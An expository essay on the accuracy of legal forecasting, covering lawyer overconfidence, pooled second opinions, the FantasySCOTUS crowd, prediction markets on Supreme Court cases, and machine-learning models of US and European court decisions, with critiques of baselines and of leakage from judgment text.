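The selection of cases for trial can make lawyers look overconfident when, as a group, they are not. Suppose that 100 plaintiffs each have a 50% chance of winning, that half of their lawyers estimate the chance at 40% and half at 60%, and that the defendants offer to settle for half of what the plaintiffs would win at trial. The plaintiffs whose lawyers said 40% accept, and the rest go to trial, where half of them win. A researcher who sees only the trials finds that the lawyers estimated 60% and won 50%, although the average estimate across all 100 cases was correct.

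Few cases reach trial. Klerman (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, found that 84% of contingency-fee cases there settled. Kiser and colleagues say their results may not apply to settled cases, since these have no verdict to compare with the offer. This is less of a problem for *Insightful or Wishful*, because the researchers also scored the 59% of cases that settled out of court. But all the lawyers in that study had expected a trial, so the sample still leaves out disputes that settled early.

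Outside experts face no pressure to settle, but they can still be misled if they look only at cases that didn't settle. Plaintiffs won only 19.5% of the medical malpractice cases in Kiser and colleagues' data, but the share of all malpractice claims that have merit could be higher, because insurers may have paid to settle strong claims.

Some errors need none of these three causes. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies in which attorneys gave an outcome a higher probability when it was described in more detail. For example, a lawyer might put the chance of a plaintiff's win at 50%, but then give 20% to a small award, 25% to a medium one and 20% to a large one, which adds up to 65%. People also tend to treat their own opinion as a guide to the judge's. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* reports an experiment in which 215 law students gave probabilities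 for four cases, and these closely followed their own view of each case. The paper attributes this to limited knowledge of the legal standard, not bias. Either error could affect a law professor with no interest in who wins.

### Second opinions

An obvious remedy is to ask a colleague. Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, gave pairs of experienced trial attorneys and pairs of law students real cases and asked them to estimate the jury's award. The six cases were all from California, with verdicts from $35,000 to $4.25 million, according to the mediator Mathie (2016), in *A second opinion can be helpful … or not*. For a verdict of $100,000, the attorneys' average error was equivalent to guessing $41,000 or $244,000. The students' average error was equivalent to guessing $15,000 or $670,000.

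Each participant then saw the partner's estimate and could revise. On average the attorneys moved only 20% of the way towards it, and 53% did not move at all. The students moved about a third of the way. Even so, the attorneys' average error shrank to the equivalent of $48,000 or $210,000, which is nearly a fifth smaller on a logarithmic scale.

Averaging the two estimates would have reduced the error further, to about the level the pairs reached in a later round, when they had to agree on one figure. Only 5.5% of the attorneys averaged the estimates. Averaging helps most when the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth. If one attorney estimates $50,000, the other estimates $170,000 and the jury awards $100,000, moving 20% of the way toward the other's estimate gives the first attorney $74,000, while averaging gives $110,000. When both estimates are too low or both are too high,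 averaging still gives an error no larger than the typical error of the two.

The attorneys had some reason to trust themselves, since they were better than the students at telling a good estimate from a bad one, but they trusted their own judgment too much. These were not their own cases, so a stake in the outcome cannot explain why they gave so little weight to a colleague's estimate. Experts in other fields could easily make the same mistake. These plaintiffs' attorneys guessed too low 63% of the time, so they were not too optimistic about the size of awards either.

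Mathie adds that a law partner with a similar practice may be a poor choice for a second opinion, because two people who think alike tend to make the same errors. Combining many people's estimates can make up for a lack of expertise. All the students' estimates combined were more accurate than the average attorney's.

### Do any other remedies work?

In a study of real cases, asking lawyers why they might lose did not reduce their overconfidence. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 212 lawyers for such reasons before the lawyers estimated their chances of winning, and did not ask the other 269 beforehand. Both groups gave an average of 64.3%, and both were overconfident when they felt sure of winning. The exercise seemed to help only pessimistic lawyers, who were less prone to underrate their chances if they had given reasons first. Eighteen lawyers declined to give any reason. Among the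 first reasons that lawyers gave, 37.5% concerned the facts of the case, 24.8% the judge or jury, and only 3.2% the attorneys' skill or preparation.

Reminding people to be neutral doesn't seem to help much either. In two of Spamann's semesters, half of the students read a message saying they were no longer advocates and should answer as sober observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the message and 31 points in the classes and groups that received their roles the same day but no message. The test had so few students, though, that it could have missed a fairly large benefit.

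Spamann describes two more demanding exercises that did eliminate the bias. In a 1997 experiment, participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. In a 2018 study, they estimated the inputs to a probability calculation one at a time and then saw the result. Neither study used lawyers. The 1997 exercise closely resembles the one that failed with practising lawyers, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suspect that people resist more when the case is really theirs.

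Experience in settling disputes may help. Kiser and colleagues found that plaintiffs whose lawyers also worked as mediators made errors in 48.5% of cases, compared with 61.2% in the main sample. But the mediators' cases covered a different and much longer period, and clients who chose such lawyers may have been more willing to compromise.

The effect of financial penalties is harder to judge. In California, a party that refuses a formal settlement offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. Plaintiffs made an error in 83% of cases where only the defendant had made such an offer, compared with 61% where neither side had. Kiser and colleagues wonder whether the penalty encourages gambling. The penalty could equally have persuaded the more realistic plaintiffs to settle, which would have removed them from the data.

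Outside forecasts have had a clearer effect, at least on settlement. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave the parties to live disputes in Mexico's largest labour court a personalized prediction of how their case would end. Settlement rates roughly doubled, but only when the worker was there to receive it. The experiment did not test whether lawyers' own forecasts improved, but it suggests that a good forecast may achieve little if only the lawyer receives it.

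## How accurate is a crowd at predicting the Supreme Court?

Pooling helped the attorneys and students who estimated jury awards, even when they worked in pairs. FantasySCOTUS has pooled forecasts of the Supreme Court since 2009, with hundreds or thousands of players a term. In the 2021 through 2024 terms, its crowd predicted between 75% and 83% of cases correctly. That is far above the 59.1% that experts scored in 2002, but always predicting a reversal would have done about as well in at least two of those four terms.

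### How the league works

Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS while working as a law clerk, as he recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The October Term 2025 of FantasySCOTUS is now in session* (2025). In the first season, more than 5,000 members made over 11,000 predictions, covering all 81 cases the Court decided. The crowd was right in more than half of the cases, and the top-ranked players were right in 75%. The Court reversed in between 71% and 80% of its cases that term, so the best players did about as well as someone who always predicted reversal.

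Anyone can join the league, with or without legal training. It usually lists a new case within days of the Court agreeing to hear it. Players predict whether each justice will vote to affirm or reverse, and get ten points for each vote they predict correctly. Only a player's last entry before the decision counts. The first prize has varied from a "golden gavel" trophy to $10,000.

Players choose a side without giving a probability, so the share who predict a reversal is not the chance of one. If 100 players each think a reversal is 60% likely, all 100 will enter "reverse", and the crowd will look unanimous about a case that every player considers close. The share would need adjusting against past results before anyone could give it a Brier score.

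### Turning 7,284 players into one forecast

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, studied the league's records from OT2011 to OT2016. They left out the first two seasons, when players predicted whether each justice would sign the majority opinion, which is a different question. Over the remaining six terms, 7,284 people made 636,859 predictions of justices' votes.

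Only six of these people played in all six terms, and the average player took part in 1.09 terms. Big prizes in the middle years attracted newcomers who soon dropped out. The number of players fell from 1,951 in OT2013 to 621 in OT2016, while the average player's forecasts rose from about seven cases a term to almost twelve. Katz and colleagues removed predictions that players had later replaced, which left 545,845 predictions, or about 140 for each justice in each case.

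The simplest way to combine these votes is to take the majority view. If most players expect a justice to reverse, the crowd's forecast for that justice is "reverse", and the nine forecasts together give the predicted outcome. But this gives a newcomer's vote the same weight as a five-year veteran's, so Katz and colleagues also tried rules for whose votes to include and how much weight to give each one.

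They used four kinds of test for membership:

- experience, meaning that a player must already have forecast some minimum number of cases, from 1 to 99
- past accuracy above a cut-off, either 62% (roughly the always-reverse rule's historical rate) or 70% (roughly the rate of statistical models)
- rank, meaning that only the top players count, from the top 1 to the top 99, by either accuracy or experience
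- a statistical test of whether a player's record was better than always predicting reversal would explain

Members could then have equal votes or votes weighted by their rank, with weights ranging from steep ones that give the leader nearly all the influence to gentle ones that spread it widely. The 99 rank cut-offs, 100 experience thresholds and 28 combinations of the other rules produce 277,200 crowds, and the plain head count brings the total to 277,201.

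Katz and colleagues then replayed the six terms with each of these crowds. Each forecast used players' records only from cases the Court had already decided, so a player who did well in February 2015 got no extra weight for it in a January 2015 case.

The table compares four of the crowds with the always-reverse rule. The percentages imply 449 cases, counting a case again if the Court heard it in a second term. The Court affirmed in 159 of them. The last two columns come from each crowd's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of reversals a forecaster catches with the share of predicted reversals that happen. These counts should be right to within a case or two.

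| Forecast | Cases right | Accuracy | Affirmances predicted | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 290 | 64.6% | 0 | n/a |
| Head count of all players | 298 | 66.4% | 248 | 128 |
| Most accurate player so far | 295 | 65.7% | 205 | 105 |
| Most accurate player with at least five cases | 327 | 72.8% | 167 | 102 |
| Best of the 277,201 crowds | 363 | 80.8% | 157 | 115 |

Over six years, the head count of all players beat always predicting reversal by eight cases. It predicted affirmance in 248 cases and was right in 128 of them, about as often as a coin flip would be. The crowd predicted affirmance far more often than the Court affirmed, much as the 2002 experts had.

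Following the most accurate player was no better, because a newcomer who has forecast a single case correctly has a perfect record. Requiring five earlier cases removes most of these lucky beginners and raises accuracy by seven points.

The best crowd used the same five-case minimum and included the 22 most accurate players, with weights that declined gently by rank. The eighth-ranked player's vote counted half as much as the leader's, and the last player's about an eighth as much. If all 22 had forecast a case, the top six could just outvote the other sixteen. Most of this crowd's improvement over the head count came from wrongly predicting an affirmance less often (42 times against 120), though it also correctly predicted fewer affirmances (115 against 128).

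### Does the best crowd deserve its 80.8%?

Katz and colleagues call their forecasts out-of-sample, and no player's future record did affect the weights. But the choice of crowd depended on the results being forecast. They identified the top-22 crowd as the best only after seeing how all 277,201 crowds had done on the same cases, so a forecaster in October 2011 would not have known to choose it.

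A search of this size can produce a high top score by luck. The average crowd was about 74% accurate, 9.5 points better than the always-reverse rule. Over 449 cases, luck typically moves a score by about two points either way. Among 1,000 unrelated crowds with a true accuracy of 74%, the luckiest would probably score about 81%.

The 277,201 crowds overlapped heavily, though. A crowd of the top 22 players and a crowd of the top 23 make nearly the same forecasts, so there were many fewer chances for a high score to arise by luck than the number of crowds suggests. Accuracy was highest for small crowds with modest experience requirements and declined gradually as crowd size or required experience grew, a pattern that luck alone would be unlikely to produce. Katz and colleagues point out that an easy guess, such as ten players with at least ten cases each, would have fallen in the range of settings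 that did well. The average of 74%, by contrast, includes many settings that no sensible person would choose, such as requiring 99 earlier cases from people who mostly played for a single term.

A fair estimate of a well-built crowd's accuracy in those years is 74% to 81%, probably in the upper 70s. That is at least nine percentage points better than always predicting reversal. Crowds' advantage over that rule doesn't depend on picking the best-performing crowd, since only eight of the 277,201 crowds failed to beat it on case outcomes. All eight gave equal votes to the top two players, who often disagreed and left the crowd without a majority.

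The cleanest test would have been to choose the best crowd on the first three terms and score it on the last three, or to fix its settings in 2017 and score it on later terms. Blackman ran the league and all three researchers had ties to the company LexPredict, so an independent test on new cases would be especially useful. The researchers promised to release the data and code, which would make such a test possible.

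### The crowd's record since 2021

The league's crowd correctly predicted 81% of cases in OT2021 and 75% in OT2022. Its accuracy was 83.05% in OT2023 and 76.36% in OT2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*. A seventeenth season opened in October 2025, but Blackman does not appear to have published a crowd score for it.

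These figures are similar to the 80.8% from the 2017 study, but the always-reverse rule had also become more accurate. Ballotpedia counted reversals in 81.8% of the Court's OT2021 cases, so the rule would have matched the crowd that term. In OT2024 the crowd was right in 42 of the league's 55 cases, and at that term's 75% reversal rate the rule would have been right in about 41.

OT2023 was probably a better term for the crowd. It was right in 49 of 59 cases, and always predicting reversal would have been right in about 42 at the long-run reversal rate of 71.4%. At that rate, the crowd would also be a few points ahead in OT2022. By these figures, the recent crowd has beaten the baseline, but by less than the nine or more points of OT2011 to OT2016.

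Blackman described OT2024 as less predictable than some recent terms. The drop in the crowd's accuracy from 83% to 76% is weak evidence of that, since four more correct forecasts would have erased it. If the crowd's true accuracy were the same in both terms, luck would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. The crowd averaged 79% over the four terms. If that were its true accuracy, it would score between about 68% and 90% in 19 out of 20 terms of 55 cases. All four terms fall well inside that range.

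Luck makes the crowd's lead over the rule of always predicting reversal even harder to measure, because the lead depends only on the cases where the crowd predicts an affirmance. Suppose a crowd predicts 12 affirmances in one term and gets eight right. It finishes four cases ahead of the rule, or seven percentage points in a term of 55 cases. Someone flipping a coin for those 12 cases would do at least as well about 19% of the time. It takes roughly 290 cases, or about five terms, to show that a forecaster who is right 80% of the time is really better than a 75% baseline, and the justices and the reversal rate can both change in that time.

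### Why majorities help

If three experts are each right 59.1% of the time, as the 2002 panel was, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 20.6% of cases (0.591³) and exactly two are right in 42.9% (3 × 0.591² × 0.409). The majority is therefore right 63.5% of the time, 4.4 points more than any one expert. The actual majorities in 2002, with ties broken by an average expert, were right about 65% of the time. With only 68 cases, the close match could be a coincidence, but groups of three should produce a gain of about this size.

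The gain grows with the size of the group. A majority of nine such experts would be right 71% of the time, a majority of 25 would be right 82% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right 97% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this result for juries in the eighteenth century. The effect reverses when each expert is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of three is right 42.5% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 16%, so a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong about cases that mislead most of its members.

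By this arithmetic, a head count of the 140 or so players who forecast an average vote should have been almost perfect if the players were as good as the 2002 experts. But the head count of all players got only 66.4% of cases right, the same as a head count of five independent experts at the 2002 rate. The players were not independent because they read the same briefs and news reports and heard the same arguments, so when the Court surprised one player, it usually surprised most of the others.

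The league's design makes this worse because FantasySCOTUS shows the crowd's current totals on each case while players can still change their entries. A player who is unsure can copy the majority, which adds a vote without adding information. A player who trails late in the season has an incentive to enter an unpopular forecast, even without believing it, because only an unpopular forecast that comes true will close the gap with the leaders.

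This helps explain why Katz and colleagues gained so much more accuracy by choosing members than by counting everyone. Adding a hundredth player who makes the same mistakes as the other 99 barely changes the forecast, while replacing a weak player with a strong one improves it. Ten to twenty proven players seem to have been enough for some individual errors to cancel out, without including too many people who were guessing.

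### What the crowd knew that the 2002 experts did not

The crowd's accuracy was 75% to 83% and the experts' was 59.1%, but the experts had to answer before oral argument and the league's players did not. We therefore can't conclude from the difference that large numbers of amateurs beat experts.

The OT2024 winner's result shows how much oral argument can help a forecaster. Kirill Muzyka, a master's student in political science at the London School of Economics with no formal training in American law, scored 4,840 of 4,950 points by predicting 484 of 495 votes correctly. That score is too high to be mostly luck, even for the best player of the season. Muzyka told Blackman that the forecasts came primarily from listening to the arguments, especially from noticing which side got friendly questions. Justices press both sides on their weak points, but they rarely help the side they mean to vote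 against.

Muzyka found Justices Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson easy to read during oral argument. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas and Barrett gave less away, so their earlier decisions mattered more for predicting their votes. Oral arguments may also be more informative than in 2002. Since the pandemic, each justice has had time set aside for questions, which Muzyka thinks makes their thinking clearer.

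Justices often come to technical cases about the wording of statutes without firm views, so Muzyka found these harder to predict than famous constitutional cases. In 2002 the experts did best, relative to the model, on technical questions of procedure. Both can be true, because legal knowledge may help with technical cases before the argument, when there is little else to go on, even if they remain among the hardest to predict.

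Oral argument does not always show who will vote with whom. In *Trump v. Barbara*, a case about the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship, the justices sounded sceptical and the administration lost. But Feldman notes that the exact line-up was harder to foresee, and justices from both ideological blocs supported the judgment. In a league that awards points for each correctly predicted vote, players can score poorly on such a case even if they name the right winner.

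The 2002 experts also had to forecast the cases the researchers assigned them. League players choose which cases to forecast, and in OT2011 to OT2016 the average player forecast only six to twelve of the 65 to 82 cases in a term. Players presumably skipped the cases they knew nothing about.

Katz and colleagues found that the average crowd was between 72% and 77% accurate on every justice, but the baseline differs because some justices vote to reverse more often than others. The crowd beat it by 15.5 points for Clarence Thomas and 14.2 for Antonin Scalia, two reliable conservatives, but by only 8.5 for Anthony Kennedy and 8.8 for John Roberts, who sat nearer the centre. The 2002 expert panel had also struggled with the justices in the middle.

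A better comparison would use only the forecasts that league players entered before oral argument, and would have specialists and amateurs answer the same questions on the same day. The first part is feasible because the league keeps players' earlier entries as well as their final ones. Until someone makes this comparison, we can't tell whether the crowd's higher score comes from its size, the selection of good players or several months of extra information.

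### Betting on the Court

Prediction markets also combine opinions, and they give people a reason to be honest about their uncertainty. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that trades at 25 cents implies a chance of about 25%. Someone who believes the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Unlike a league entry, the price is a probability, and people who know more can bet more.

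Large markets of the kind Cherry and Rogers wanted for the Supreme Court now exist. On 2 September 2025 the trading platforms Kalshi and Polymarket opened contracts on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a case about whether an emergency-powers statute allowed President Trump to impose sweeping tariffs. Traders staked more than $10 million. Through September and October the price on Polymarket implied a 40% to 50% chance that the government would win, and it barely moved when the two sides filed their briefs.

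On the morning of the oral argument, 5 November, the market price of a government win was about 40%. It fell to 18% while the government's lawyer was still speaking, then settled at around 25%. In February 2026 the Court ruled against the tariffs. A 25% forecast of a government win therefore gets a Brier score of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a 40% forecast, so the argument moved traders in the right direction. The change also gives some idea of what the 2002 experts missed by having to forecast before oral argument.

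One correct call is weak evidence of how accurate these markets are. If a market is well calibrated, the government should win about one in four of the cases where its chance is priced at 25%, and checking that takes many cases. A proper test would record the market price for every argued case at a fixed time, such as the day after argument, and compare the Brier scores with those of a constant forecast at the reversal rate. The cases would also have to be representative. Traders prefer blockbuster cases, and if Muzyka is right that these are easier to forecast, a good record on them would overstate how well markets would do on a typical bankruptcy or benefits case.

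Wording also matters more for markets than for the league. Players in the league predict votes to affirm or reverse, which the Court's opinions usually make plain, but a contract on whether the Court will "rule in favor" of a policy needs written terms for how to treat a partial win. The forecasting firm Good Judgment noticed an oversight in Polymarket's wording of the tariff contract, although the oversight made no difference in the end. The firm split the issue into two questions for its own forecasters, and the first covered only the "reciprocal" tariffs.

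## How much of a published model's accuracy is skill?

The model that beat the experts in 2002 worked only while the same nine justices sat together. Researchers have since built models that work for any set of justices, and others that use the text of a case, with published accuracies between 70% and 87%. These figures mostly overstate how well anyone could have forecast the decisions. Some of the models beat a simple rule by only a few percentage points, and others relied on text that did not exist until the court had ruled.

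### Two centuries of Supreme Court forecasts

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) reports the most ambitious test, in which a model forecast about 28,000 decisions and 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015, almost the whole history of the Court. PLOS ONE published the model paper in April 2017, according to Illinois Tech's *Researchers Predict SCOTUS Decisions With Improved Accuracy*. The same three researchers also studied the FantasySCOTUS crowd.

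The program forecast the terms in order, using only decisions from earlier terms. After forecasting the 1950 term, for example, it added that term's decisions to its data and forecast 1951. It did not update within a term, so its forecast of a January case used only what the Court had decided by the previous October. This is a forward test, meaning a test on events that come after all the data a model has used.

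Most of the inputs come from the Supreme Court Database, which Harold Spaeth (whose coding scheme the 2002 team used) and many others compiled. They include the justice, the month of argument, the two parties, the court the case came from, the reason the Court took it and which of 384 issues the case raised. A program cannot do arithmetic on a label such as "copyright", so Katz and colleagues turned each label into a set of yes-or-no columns, ending up with 1,501 columns in all.

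They also gave the program a running record for each justice: the share of past votes to reverse, the share of dissents, the usual political direction, and how far each of these differed from the Court as a whole. Another input was the distance between the justice's usual direction and that of the ruling under review. A new justice starts with an empty record while the others keep theirs, so the model can keep making predictions when the Court's membership changes.

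The forecasts come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many classification trees. Each tree is fitted to a random sample of past votes and a random choice of columns. A single tree, like those used in 2002, can change a lot if a few past cases change. Averaging many trees partly cancels out their individual errors, as it does with the errors of FantasySCOTUS players. Katz and colleagues started with 125 trees, added five each term and began a new forest when a justice joined or left. If most of the predicted votes favoured reversal, the model forecast a reversal.

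The table compares the model with three simple rules over the whole period. The figures for the last two rules follow from Katz and colleagues' published reversal counts.

| Forecast, 1816–2015 | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| Most frequent outcome of the last ten terms | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| Never predict a reversal | about 60% | about 62% |
| Always predict a reversal | about 40% | about 38% |

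The model beats a rule that always predicts reversal by 30 points, but that rule is a weak baseline. For most of its history the Court affirmed more often than it reversed, because it could not choose its cases as freely as it does now, so nobody in 1850 would have used the rule. Katz and colleagues therefore built a harder baseline, which predicts whatever outcome was most frequent over the previous ten terms. They chose ten after trying other lengths on the full two centuries of data. That gave the baseline some benefit of hindsight, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to the model.

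The model beat the ten-term rule by 2.7 points on cases. It got about 760 more cases right over two centuries, or slightly fewer than four a term, and made about one-twelfth fewer mistakes than the rule. This lead is too consistent over 28,000 cases to be luck. When Katz and colleagues compared the yearly scores, the p-value was about 0.00001 on one test and 0.03 on a more cautious one. The reported lead on votes is 5.7 points, but the paper's breakdown of right and wrong votes implies an accuracy closer to 70% than to the reported 71.9%, which would reduce the lead to about four points.

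### When the lead disappeared

In the first decades of the test, the model was less accurate than the ten-term rule, probably because 25 years of decisions gave it too little to learn from. It began to beat the rule consistently after the Civil War, especially from 1888, when Melville Fuller became Chief Justice. Over the last hundred years of the test, it beat the rule by nearly 5%.

After John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005, the model did worse relative to both the ten-term rule and always predicting reversal. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether something about the Court had changed, but thought the Roberts Court was less predictable than its predecessors. A simpler explanation is that always predicting reversal had become harder to beat. The Court reversed in 63% of cases over the last 35 terms of the test, but petitioners won about 68% of cases from 2000 on. A five-point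 gain for that rule can erase a model's small lead even if the model forecasts as well as before.

The 70.2% may also describe a forecast made very late. One of the model's inputs is the time between oral argument and decision, which is useful because the Court tends to release unanimous decisions quickly. In the three terms before the study, nearly all of the ten fastest decisions each term were 9–0. Someone using the model on a live case would set this input to zero at argument and increase it as the weeks went by. A rerun of past cases with the final delay filled in corresponds to a forecast on the eve of the decision, and a lawyer deciding in October whether to settle would not know that delay.

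A related weakness is that the database's coders classify a case after the Court has decided it, whereas the 2002 team took the issue from the petitioner's brief. If the justices treat a free-speech dispute as a question of procedure, the coders may label it procedural, which a forecaster could not have known before the decision. This probably matters little for inputs such as the lower court or the identity of the parties.

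### Shuffled cases

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, reported a higher accuracy, 74.0%, for cases from 2005 to 2015. Always predicting that the petitioner wins gets 68.0%, so their model was six points better in the same years that the random forest had performed poorly.

Kaufman and colleagues used AdaBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the cases the earlier trees got wrong. The inputs were the usual facts about each case and 55 variables they calculated from transcripts of the justices' remarks at oral argument.

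The model's gain over the baseline came from the oral arguments. With only the background facts of each case, it was more than seven percentage points less accurate than always predicting a win for the petitioner. None of the other models tested on those facts beat that rule either, including the paper's own random forest. With only the oral argument data, the paper's model reached 72.5% accuracy. So for the modern Court, there is little sign that a model without the arguments can predict case outcomes better than the baseline.

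Kaufman and colleagues tested the model by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the cases at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine, forecast the tenth, and repeated this until they had forecast every group. No case is in its own training data, so the test detects a model that has only memorised old cases. But the random split ignores dates, so the model can forecast a 2008 case using decisions the Court made later in 2008, or in 2015.

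A real forecaster cannot learn from cases that come after the one being forecast. Elena Kagan joined the Court in 2010, and nobody that autumn could have known how her questions from the bench related to the outcomes of cases. In the shuffled test, the model could learn this from most of the cases argued in her first five years before it forecast one from her first month. Related cases also tend to reach the Court together. The Court decided the two Michigan admissions cases on the same day, and a random split of that term's cases could have put one in the training data and the other in the test data.

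It is hard to say how much this added to the 74%. Testing the same model on the terms from 2016 to 2018, with everything fixed beforehand, would have shown how much. The model probably would have kept some of its six-point gain, because oral argument does carry information and the gain amounts to dozens of cases over the period. But Katz and colleagues used a forward test, which is harder, so their 70% and this model's 74% don't show which model is better.

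Kaufman and colleagues describe their gain as about seven extra cases in a term of 80, but six percentage points of 80 cases is just under five. They also call it almost triple the gain Katz and colleagues had reported for their random forest. That ratio holds only if one subtracts the modern 68% baseline from the random forest's average over two centuries. The random forest's gain over the ten-term rule, which covers the same cases, was 2.7 points, so the ratio is closer to two.

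### Facts written after the verdict

Other researchers gave their programs the text of the case instead of coded variables. Much of this work concerns the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments are public and have separate sections, in a fixed order, for the procedure, facts, legal arguments and verdict, so a program can easily pick out one section and leave out another.

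In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) used 584 judgments about torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. They removed the verdict, counted how often the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases appeared in the remaining text, and trained a classifier that gives each one a weight for or against a violation. The classifier was right in 79% of cases on average. The facts section was the most useful part of the text for prediction. Aletras and colleagues took this as support for the view that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal doctrine.

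The study used equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, 29 points below the classifier's 79%. In the Court's full database, about 66% of judgments find a violation. If the classifier is equally good at recognising both outcomes, it would still score 79% on a realistic mix, but always predicting a violation would score 66%, so the classifier's lead would fall to 13 points.

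Few complaints reach a judgment. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications at an earlier stage and issued 891 judgments on the merits. By far the best forecast for a new complaint is that the Court will never rule on its substance. The classifier cannot predict which complaints will reach a judgment, because the Court does not publish the rejected cases.

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) improved the test by using about 11,500 cases instead of 584 and by testing models on later cases than those they were trained on. The training cases ran up to 2013, and the test set had 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018, with the real share of violations. The best model, a version of the language model BERT adapted to long documents, had a macro-F1 score of 82.0, compared with 39.7 for always predicting a violation.

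Macro-F1 makes the rule of always predicting a violation look worse than it is. It averages the F1 scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The rule scores about 79 for violations and zero for non-violations, an average of 39.7, even though it is right in 66% of cases. The published precision and recall imply that the best model was right in about 86% of cases, and that it correctly identified nearly all the violations and about three in five non-violations. Its 20-point lead in accuracy is still large, but much smaller than its 42-point lead on macro-F1.

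A baseline also beat the best model on another of their tasks, predicting how important the Court would rate a case on a scale from 1 to 4. Most cases get a 4, and always predicting a 4 gave an average error of 0.37, against 0.44 for the best model. Chalkidis and colleagues point out that such a rule is useless in practice because it can't tell a landmark case from a routine one. The model did have some skill at telling them apart.

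The more serious problem is that the Court writes the facts section itself, as part of the judgment. In one of Chalkidis and colleagues' examples, the Court writes that police officers beat the applicant for several hours and that an examination found concussion. In the original complaint, the beating would have been an allegation, which the government might have denied. An unqualified account like this strongly suggests that the Court believed the applicant. A program that has learned to associate such sentences with violations is partly detecting a decision that the judges had already made.

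Leakage occurs when a model receives information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. Removing the verdict from a judgment doesn't stop it, because judges also choose which facts to mention and how to word them. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged the risk and described the published facts as a crude stand-in for the papers the parties file. They thought the damage was limited because the Court usually takes its facts from national courts that have already heard the dispute, it has to sound impartial, and the parties seldom contest the facts. These points are reasonable, but they don't show how much leakage there was. The third is also weakest in cases about police violence, where the two sides may well disagree about what happened.

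### How few papers forecast anything

Masha Medvedeva, then a researcher at the University of Groningen, and her colleagues have made this criticism most forcefully. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) separates three tasks that other researchers had all called prediction. Identifying an outcome means finding the verdict in the full text of a judgment, which is useful for sorting archives. Categorising a judgment means working out the verdict from the rest of the text. Forecasting, the only one of the three that would help a person with a pending case, means predicting the verdict from documents that existed before it.

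By that standard, very little of the literature is about forecasting. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that 12 (7%) did. The article also notes that leakage affects hundreds of papers in other sciences, so lawyers and legal researchers are not unusually careless. Judgments are free to download in bulk, but the complaints and briefs filed before them are mostly hard to obtain.

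Şulea and colleagues (2017) reported very high scores on about 127,000 cases from the French Court of Cassation, the country's highest court for civil and criminal cases, and attributed the scores to the court's predictability. But their program took the whole case description as input, and they chose the test cases at random. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) points to a strong possibility that the text included the outcome.

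The problem has persisted. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a study of leaks in legal tests built from court registries, includes a French prompt that tells a language model to predict the result from the facts of the case but then supplies the decision itself.

Judgments of the Strasbourg Court can be forecast before they are made, because the Court publishes summaries of many cases when it first notifies the government concerned, often years before it rules. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that forecasts judgments from these summaries and shows the forecasts next to the Court's decisions. The 2002 team similarly posted its forecasts before oral argument.

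In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues found that models did worse when trained on documents from before the judgment than on text from the judgments themselves. Leakage probably explains part of the drop. But early summaries also omit evidence and arguments that the judges later considered, which is legitimate information for a model to use, so leakage alone can't explain the size of the drop.

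### Case Cruncher Alpha against the lawyers

The best-known contest between lawyers and a program that worked from text took place in London in October 2017. CaseCrunch, a start-up run by four current and former Cambridge law students, invited commercial lawyers to compete with its program, Case Cruncher Alpha. Contestants had to predict whether the Financial Ombudsman Service had upheld each of a set of complaints about payment protection insurance (PPI), which British banks had sold with loans to millions of customers, often improperly. Customers could complain to the Ombudsman if they were unhappy with their bank's answer.

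The organisers took real, decided complaints and removed names, dates and other identifying details. In all, 112 lawyers registered, from firms such as Allen & Overy and DLA Piper. Over a week, they submitted 775 predictions, working unsupervised and with any resources they liked. They got 483 right, or 62.3%, and the program got 20,174 of 23,291 right, or 86.6%, according to Legal IT Insider's *‘Machine beats man’ in CaseCrunch lawyer challenge*. (The BBC's *The robot lawyers are here* gave the lawyers 66.3%, which doesn't fit the counts.)

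The organisers published no baseline. The Ombudsman upheld 40% of PPI complaints in April to June 2017, down from 57% a year earlier, according to Insurance Age's *Ombudsman reveals slight fall in PPI cases for start of financial year*. Someone who always predicted the more common result would have been right 60% of the time at the first rate and 57% at the second. With 775 predictions, luck can move a score by more than three points either way, so the lawyers' 62.3% is hardly distinguishable from the score this rule would get. The share of upheld complaints in the contest's own data may have been different, but it isn't in the organisers' statement or the figures they released afterwards.

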